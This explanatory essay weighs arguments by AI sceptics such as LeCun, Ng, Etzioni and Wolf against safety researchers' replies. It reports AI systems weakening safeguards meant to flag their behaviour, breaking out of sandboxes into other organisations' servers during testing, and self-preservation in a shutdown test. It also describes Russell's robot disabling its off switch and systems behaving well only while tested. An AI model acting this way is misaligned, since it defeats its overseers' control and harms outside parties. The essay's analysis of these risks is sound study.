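In February 2020 Etzioni published a list of "canaries in the coal mines of AI" in *MIT Technology Review*, new abilities that would warn people of human-level AI before it arrived. That October, in Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020), he explained that he was tired of speculative arguments about whether AGI was five years away and wanted something more empirical. He ruled out the full Turing test as a canary because an AI that truly passed it would already be at human level. *Response to Oren Etzioni*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reprints his article with objections between the paragraphs.

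Etzioni's favourite canary, or early sign of human-level AI, was an AI that formulates its own learning problems. He thought the term "machine learning" gave machines too much credit, like saying that baby penguins fish when their parents catch the fish, chew it and feed it to them. People choose the problem, label the data and write the loss function (the formula that scores a model's errors), and the machine only finds the statistical patterns. The critic on LessWrong, who rejected most of the article, agreed that AI would probably not reach this milestone in the next ten years.

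By late 2026, Etzioni's warning sign has partly appeared. A coding agent asked to train an image classifier can collect and label the data, choose the loss function and run the training, which covers most of what Etzioni listed as human work. But a person still decides that the classifier is worth having. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and if that system chose its own problems, the warning sign would have fully appeared.

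Etzioni's second canary was self-driving cars, but he counted only human-level driving as a warning. That included handling unusual situations, such as a person in a wheelchair crossing the street. He still wanted more limited self-driving cars on the roads as soon as they reduced accidents. Waymo's taxis keep to prepared areas, so by his standard the warning has not come.

The third was an AI doctor that could interview patients, consider complications and consult colleagues across a wide range of unexpected cases. Google researchers reported in *Nature* in 2025 that their chatbot AMIE had diagnosed patients more accurately than primary care physicians did. The patients were actors, and the consultations took place by text, which favors a chatbot over a doctor. AMIE interviewed patients well under these easy conditions, but Etzioni asked for the whole job, so this sign has not appeared either.

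Etzioni's fourth canary was AI passing limited versions of the Turing test, and this has happened. He gave Amazon's assistant Alexa as an example of failure. When he told it that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on "because it is too large" and asked what to do, it did not know. He wrote that it would be a canary if Alexa could hold "a substantive dialogue on a rich topic". ChatGPT could do so less than three years later. Etzioni also told Stanford that anyone asking him to run a proper Turing test would first have to get their program through the SAT, the American college entrance exam. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 710 out of 800 in reading and writing and 700 out of 800 in mathematics. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) says that the popular version of the Turing test "went whooshing by" without changing daily life much.

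In his 2020 article, Etzioni quoted Ng's remark that worrying about evil AI is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and added that Ng was "entirely correct" until the canaries started dying. By that rule, the comparison stopped being correct when that canary died, around the end of 2022. Etzioni also wrote that once a canary died there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do. The LessWrong critic replied that a canary's death was supposed to mean human-level AI was not far off, and that preparing for it might take many years.

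Etzioni's view on this point has held up better than his critic suggested, since human-level AI had still not arrived about four years after the fourth warning sign, or "canary," appeared. But neither of them expected the sign to appear so soon. In 2020 Etzioni thought AI was decades away from the versatility of a five-year-old, and the critic agreed that substantive conversation was far off. Because such a sign can appear so suddenly, it is a poor guide to when preparation should begin.

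### Power tools

By early 2026 Etzioni was building agents himself, and he complained that they were unreliable. He told an audience near Seattle that an agent might save him an hour and a half on one request and produce garbage on a nearly identical one. "We haven't achieved artificial reliability," he said, according to GeekWire. He also rejected the claim by Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, that people are witnessing the birth of a new digital species, calling agents "power tools, but still tools working on our behalf".

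The evidence supports Etzioni on reliability, but the unreliability he describes may largely come from users not knowing beforehand which tasks an agent can do. METR's tests suggest this, because on most tasks GPT-5 either consistently succeeded or consistently failed. This is still a serious problem for anyone who has to delegate work. It is easier to solve than random failure, because users can learn which tasks an agent can do, although this changes with each new model.

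Calling agents tools is a separate claim, and greater reliability would not make it truer. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Agents differ in this from power tools, which do not remove their own guards. An agent can be unreliable, useful and built to serve its owner, and still do things its owner would have forbidden.

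GeekWire's account of the evening contains no date for human-level AI and nothing about extinction. Etzioni said he would bet against OpenAI's shares if he did that sort of thing, but his reason was its business model.

### Wolf's straight-A student

Wolf accepts that AI will become very good at answering hard questions but doubts that this will lead to great science. Amodei had suggested that powerful AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and compress a century of discovery into five to ten years. Wolf replied in *The Einstein AI model* (March 2025) that current trends would instead produce "a country of yes-men on servers".

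Wolf drew on his own career. He had been a straight-A student who could predict exam questions, but when he began a PhD he was shocked to find himself a mediocre researcher. He could not come up with ideas that weren't already in books, and he found it hard to question what he had learned. He concluded that great science takes a different ability from doing well in school. Copernicus had to propose that the Earth goes round the Sun when his whole "training dataset", in Wolf's phrase, placed the Earth at the centre. Benchmarks such as Humanity's Last Exam contain very hard questions with known answers, like the exams Wolf did well on as a student.

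Amodei and Wolf both use the gene-editing method CRISPR as evidence. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to turn it into a general tool for editing genes. Amodei infers that people could have made the discovery much earlier, and that many more talented researchers, human or artificial, could raise the rate of such discoveries tenfold or more. Wolf infers that, besides knowing the facts, somebody had to ask whether CRISPR could be used for something else entirely. They agree that one or two big discoveries a year account for most scientific progress, but disagree about whether a machine that gets better at answering questions will also start to produce important ones.

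Amodei and Wolf are also talking about slightly different machines. Amodei assumes for the sake of argument that powerful AI exists, with abilities beyond a Nobel laureate's, and asks what it would do. Wolf doubts that current training methods lead to such a system. He also replaces Amodei's "geniuses" with "Einsteins", which is a higher standard.

### Who asked the question?

In 2026 AI systems settled several famous problems in mathematics. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. Paul Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and had conjectured that the maximum number grows only slightly faster than *n*.

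By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture, which goes back to Ott-Heinrich Keller in 1939, says that a map built from polynomials has an inverse also built from polynomials if its Jacobian determinant, a measure of how much the map stretches volume near each point, is the same nonzero number everywhere. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to check but that brute force would be highly unlikely to find it.

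On December 2 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem, which mathematicians usually trace to John von Neumann's work in the 1930s, is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some nontrivial closed subspace into itself. The paper constructs an operator that does not. A formal version passed computer proof checkers, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

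People posed all three questions decades before anyone built a language model. Wolf had also anticipated such results in a postscript to his essay, where he wrote that AI would soon produce at least one proof more elegant than the best mathematicians' work, but that this would not count as a paradigm shift. His example of a paradigm shift in mathematics was connecting unrelated fields in a way that opens a new area of research. By that standard, the 2026 results are superb work but not a paradigm shift.

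They do refute another of Wolf's claims. "In science, asking the question is the hard part, it's not finding the answer," he told Nolan (2025), in *AI is more likely to create a generation of ‘yes-men on servers’*, adding that the answer is often quite obvious once the question is asked. Erdős's question was easy to state, but answering it took 80 years. The result also contradicted what most specialists expected, so the model did not simply repeat the consensus in its training data. Still, the question had two possible answers, and trying the unpopular one takes less independence than Copernicus needed.

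Wolf's standard is also slow to apply. He observes that paradigm shifts usually win Nobel Prizes once everybody has assessed them, and for CRISPR gene editing this took from 2012 to 2020. If an AI had such an idea in 2026, scientists might not agree on its importance until the 2030s. As a quicker check, Wolf suggested giving a model the background to a recent discovery it has never seen and finding out whether it starts generating the right questions. He admitted that this is hard to arrange, because developers train models on nearly everything people have written.

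In June 2026 Wolf published a post about the "AGI age". His use of the phrase does not retract his earlier essay. Most people are not a Copernicus, so a machine could match them at most intellectual work without being one.

### Can models recognise a good question?

Research on judgement tests Wolf's view more directly. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Sarah Wang reran the test in November for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026), and two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

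With only 92 pairs, someone flipping a coin would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. The best model's 60% is therefore barely distinguishable from guessing, and the difference between it and its successors means little. The gap between models and humans is too large to dismiss as chance. The humans' score shows that experts often disagree about which proposal is better, and choosing between two proposals is easier than thinking of one.

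The lack of any visible gain is the best evidence for Wolf, because AI systems were solving famous problems in mathematics during the same months. A likely reason is that research questions have no equivalent of a proof checker, and often the only way to test a question is to spend months pursuing it. Wolf wrote that models would not produce scientific revolutions until someone found a way to reward them for questioning what they know. TASTE covers one young field, and its results may not carry over to biology or physics, but they suggest that developers have not yet found a way to do this.

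## Why do they dismiss extinction warnings, and how do safety researchers answer?

A machine that never asks an original question could still be dangerous, so doubts about AI's abilities do not settle whether it could cause a catastrophe. LeCun and Ng dismiss extinction warnings for other reasons. LeCun thinks intelligent machines will not want to take over and that engineers will make them safe step by step. Ng thinks extinction is extremely unlikely and that companies profit from the fear of it.

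### Would a machine want power?

In September 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Intelligence helps achieve goals, they wrote, but does not supply them. They argued that humans link intelligence with dominance because intelligence helped their primate ancestors gain status and have offspring. Orangutans are clever too, but they live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. In LeCun and Zador's view, AI systems have no survival instinct because they did not evolve.

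Safety researchers generally agree that intelligence does not supply goals, but they worry about the goals that people give AI systems. Whatever a system is trying to do, it will usually do it better if it keeps running and has more resources. They call this "instrumental convergence", because very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps.

When LeCun posted the article on Facebook, Stuart Russell answered with a toy example. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables the person. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the person switches the robot off with probability *p*. The robot earns 1 − *p* on average if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button. Pressing the button is therefore better however small *p* is, and the robot needs no hatred or survival instinct to do it.

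LeCun did not dispute the mathematics, but replied that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguards, and that nobody builds cars without brakes. In the toy example, a safeguard could be a penalty *c* for pressing the button, so that the robot would leave the person alone whenever *c* is larger than *p*. If that failed, people could add new terms to the objective, attack the machine physically, or build a second AI solely to stop the first.

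A penalty covers only what its designers thought of. Zador suggested that an all-powerful robot would not need to kill anyone, because it could put a force field around its off switch. Russell pointed out that people want to avoid a robot that nobody can switch off, too. He also used LeCun's employer, Facebook, as an example. LeCun had mentioned that the company stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, after seeing the side effects. Russell thought this proved that clever people do give powerful systems the wrong objective, but LeCun thought it proved that they notice the mistake and correct it.

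By the end they had narrowed the disagreement. LeCun accepted that nobody can foresee every consequence of an objective, so people must be able to change it. He doubted that anyone would accidentally build a system both powerful enough to threaten humanity and impossible to correct. Yoshua Bengio thought the problem was probably solvable but still unsolved, and he worried that mistakes would do more harm and leave less time to react as systems became more powerful.

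Russell's example proves that an ideal optimiser with a crude goal would disable its off switch, but it does not prove that training produces ideal optimisers. Alex Turner, then working on a mathematical theory of power-seeking, complained in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that both sides had missed the real question of how probable such behaviour is. The orangutan example is similarly limited, because it shows that an intelligent creature can lack a wish to dominate, but not that developers know how to build one.

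Experiments have not settled the matter either. In one test, a chatbot learned that its operators were shutting it down, and Geoffrey Hinton said of the test that such systems "want to survive like we do". Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) casts doubt on that interpretation, because the researchers had told the chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs and had given it an email explaining how to copy itself to another server. Instrumental convergence predicts self-preservation under those conditions, even without a survival instinct. But a test with such heavy hints is weak evidence of how often self-preservation would occur in ordinary use.

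### Safe like a jet engine

LeCun told Griffiths (2023) that making AI safe is "just another engineering problem". Nobody has invented human-level AI yet, so he compared asking how to make it safe to asking in 1930 how to make turbojets safe. He expects developers to start with systems much less intelligent than people, run them in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) where developers can turn them off, and gradually make them smarter. If a safe version proves impossible, he expects developers to stop, as engineers gave up on nuclear-powered cars.

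Malo Bourgon heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about AI. In December 2023 he told a forum at the US Senate that general AI systems would be different and that "the same playbook" of the last fifty years would not work (Bourgon, 2023, *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*). The usual playbook relies on learning from accidents. Two Comet jetliners broke up in flight in 1954, killing 56 people. Investigators traced the cause to metal fatigue, and their findings made later aircraft safer. If an AI more capable than its overseers escaped their control and worked to stay free, there might be no chance to investigate and try again.

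LeCun answers that superintelligence will not appear suddenly. He expects gradual progress to bring small failures first, which people would learn from. Those lessons would help if the small failures resembled the large ones. But a system able to recognise a test could behave well until the test was over, and its developers would wrongly conclude that it was safe. Jet engines are a poor guide here because they run the same way whether or not they are being inspected.

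LeCun also proposes a planning system, built with JEPA, in which guardrails would be terms in the cost function, so the machine would have to take them into account in every plan. But this requires turning "do not hurt anyone" into a number that the machine can compute from its own predictions. A planner that searches many plans for the lowest cost will tend to find the ones whose harm isn't reflected in this number. LeCun told Griffiths that nobody had built his solution and that "we don't know if it works".

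In the same interview, LeCun called existing language models "intrinsically unsafe" and said they would remain so if scaling took them to human-level intelligence. His lack of worry therefore depends on his technical forecast. Someone who expects language models to reach human level could accept his view of their safety and be alarmed. His forecast also assumes that AI will receive the kind of enormous effort that made turbojets reliable, and Bengio and Russell call the risk serious partly because they want people to make that effort.

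### One in 10 million

Ng gave the same Senate forum a number. In Ng's *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, he broke one route to extinction over the next century into three steps. First, a leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity, to which he gave a chance of less than 0.1%. Second, other leading AI systems fail to notice or stop it (less than 1%). Third, it gains the means to kill everyone, perhaps through nuclear weapons (less than 1%). Multiplying them gives

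0.1% × 1% × 1% = 1 in 10 million

At that rate, AI would cause human extinction about once in a billion years. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and some of its assumptions debatable, but said he believed the risk was "vanishingly small". In the 2023 survey, more than a third of AI researchers put the risk at 10% or more, at least a million times his figure, although their question also covered other outcomes as bad as extinction. Ng distrusts such polls because he thinks people overestimate the odds of vivid, unlikely disasters.

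Breaking the risk into steps helps critics see which step they dispute. But multiplying the figures is valid only if each is estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have already happened. If one leading system has gone rogue, the methods for controlling it have failed. Rival systems trained in similar ways may have the same fault, which would make them less likely to raise the alarm. Making each of Ng's figures ten times higher raises the result to 1 in 10,000. The calculation also leaves out outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control.

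Ng bases his first figure partly on his observation that today's AI systems already know people want them to obey the law and avoid harm. Safety researchers reply that a system can know what people want without being motivated by it, just as a swindler can know what his victims want without caring about it.

He also addressed misuse, telling the senators that ChatGPT can give sensible advice on winning an Olympic medal, but that winning one is still hard, as is the laboratory work needed to make a biological weapon. He expects an early warning, because drug companies would be producing new cures quickly and cheaply before a poorly funded terrorist group could make a weapon. LeCun argues that good people will have more powerful AI than those who would misuse it, because they are more numerous and better funded. His argument assumes that defence is about as easy as attack, which may not be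 true of a new disease.

### Two encounters in June 2023

At a Munk Debate in Toronto on June 22, 2023, LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell faced Bengio and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark over the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, sided with Bengio and Tegmark but noted that their opponents disagreed with each other. LeCun thought superhuman AI was possible in the foreseeable future and would be docile, while Mitchell thought it was not possible in that time. LeCun compared the risk to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million.

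Before the debate, Tegmark had told Griffiths about three ways AI could cause human extinction. An AI could relentlessly pursue a goal that conflicts with people's goals, or a murderous person could use an obedient AI to kill as many people as possible. In the third, companies, armies and governments that hand their decisions to AI would outcompete those that do not, until people were neither in control nor needed. This would not require a machine with a drive for power, so LeCun's argument about drives does not address it.

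Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it. The voting system failed at the end, so people voted by email. An early count gave 61% to 39%, and the final tally was 64% to 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell. The swing means little, because even with 1,000 emailed votes the margin of error would be about three points, and people who emailed a vote may differ from those who didn't.

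Ng and Hinton had a friendlier exchange that month, in a filmed conversation about catastrophic risk. They agreed that AI scientists should try to reach a consensus on the risks, as climate scientists have on climate change, because this would lead to better policy. They also agreed that AI models understand the world to some extent, and hoped that settling such technical questions would bring the two sides closer on risk. Their own agreement on this question did not bring them closer, and by the autumn they were arguing in public about motives.

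### Do the doubters know the arguments?

One explanation for the disagreement is that many AI researchers have never studied the case for worrying. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and got 111 responses. The answers formed two clusters. Respondents in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own and that people could always turn them off. Those in the other saw AI as an agent that might escape control.

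Most respondents (77%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks. When Field asked about instrumental convergence, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. The people who knew least about such ideas tended to worry least, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity more than from disagreement.

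The evidence for this is weak. Respondents who knew about instrumental convergence were more likely to reject the claim that people overstate the risks, but the correlation was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. About ten respondents were safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship programme that funded the survey, and they know the vocabulary because they already worry about the risks. Respondents also read a short passage, which for some was Russell's argument for concern, and their opinions barely changed. The response rate was about 10%, and people interested in the subject may have been more likely to answer.

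LeCun does not dismiss the warnings out of unfamiliarity with the arguments. He told Russell in 2019 that he understood instrumental convergence and thought it would matter only in a fantasy world.

### The dispute of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, Wolf's company. OpenAI called the break-in a "significant security incident", according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, and Meta reported a similar case in early August. In the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, people had disabled some of the guardrails.

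On September 8 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post accusing his former employers of gambling with people's lives. Constantin reports that the post reached 150 million views. Several leading researchers supported him. Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential AI safety paper with Dario Amodei in 2016, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). On September 12 Amodei called for the industry to slow down, warning that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards.

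On September 17 Ng told Bloomberg TV that the extinction warnings were "much more science fiction than science" and repeated his complaint that the industry stokes them. Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, had looked into the wave of resignation posts that followed Coxon's and found that the posts were imitative rather than coordinated.

On October 1, LeCun told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about the rogue agents and that the incidents were "totally preventable". He said the agents had done what people asked of them, but the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He also called Amodei "deluded", as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*. Later that month, in Seoul, he rejected calls for a slowdown.

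On October 4 the French newspaper Libération published an interview with Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer now at Inria, France's national computing research institute. Jordan blamed "bad engineering practices" and said chemical engineers would never allow explosions just to see how bad they could get (Cerf, 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*). He described superintelligence as a science-fiction term and dismissed calls for a slowdown as "theater".

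LeCun and Jordan are probably right that better containment would have prevented the intrusions, and the incidents are not evidence that AI wants to dominate anyone. But Russell's coffee robot had no such desire. It did what its designers asked in a way they would have forbidden, and LeCun describes the agents in much the same way.

Poor containment also undermines LeCun's jet-engine argument. In 2023 he expected early systems to be safe partly because developers would keep them in sandboxes. Three years later, sandboxes at some of the world's best-funded laboratories had failed to contain their systems. Three companies reported similar failures within weeks of one another, which gives Ng less reason to be confident that one company's systems would catch another's.

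The intrusions are good evidence that developers make the mistakes safety researchers fear. They do not show that a failure would be impossible to recover from. People discovered them, stopped them and published what had happened, which is how LeCun thinks engineering should improve. The intrusions are also weak evidence about whether such a mistake could end in extinction.

### Who gains from fear, and who from calm?

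Ng told the senators in 2023 that large companies hype fear to get licensing and reporting rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. He added that nonprofits raise money to fight dangers they invented and that individuals earn speaking fees. He had made the same charge against large companies in an Australian newspaper a few weeks earlier. Hinton replied that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat. LeCun sided with Ng and told Hinton that he and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to ban open research, according to Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023).

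Some people who warn about extinction do have a financial interest in doing so. OpenAI and Anthropic could afford to comply with rules that would cripple a small rival. Jordan expects that after the two companies go public, "saving humanity" will be a convenient excuse for missing a quarterly target. He also says that young researchers who resign in protest keep their stock options. MIRI and similar nonprofits need donors who share their fears.

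The doubters have financial interests too. The U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists Ng as managing general partner of AI Fund, whose startups would pay some of the cost of strict rules. LeCun was then working for Meta, which was giving away its language models and stood to lose from restrictions on open releases. His investors at AMI Labs are now betting against language models.

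Both sides also include people with much less money at stake. Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, and Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, addressed the forum as university professors. Mitchell and Jordan, who dismiss the same warnings, are also academics. Financial interest therefore cannot explain the whole disagreement, and even people who have such an interest may be right.

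Ng argues that governments should regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself, and this argument does not depend on anyone's motives. He compares AI to an electric motor, which can power a blender or a weapon, and would regulate the blender and the weapon but not the motor. By his definition, a model that a company is still testing in its own data centre is technology, and it becomes an application when engineers build a product with it. Anthropic's models broke into other organisations during testing, when there was no product for a regulator to inspect.

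He does support some rules, however. He asked the senators to require more transparency from companies that reach many users, and to fund government agencies to estimate the odds of an AI catastrophe more rigorously than he had.
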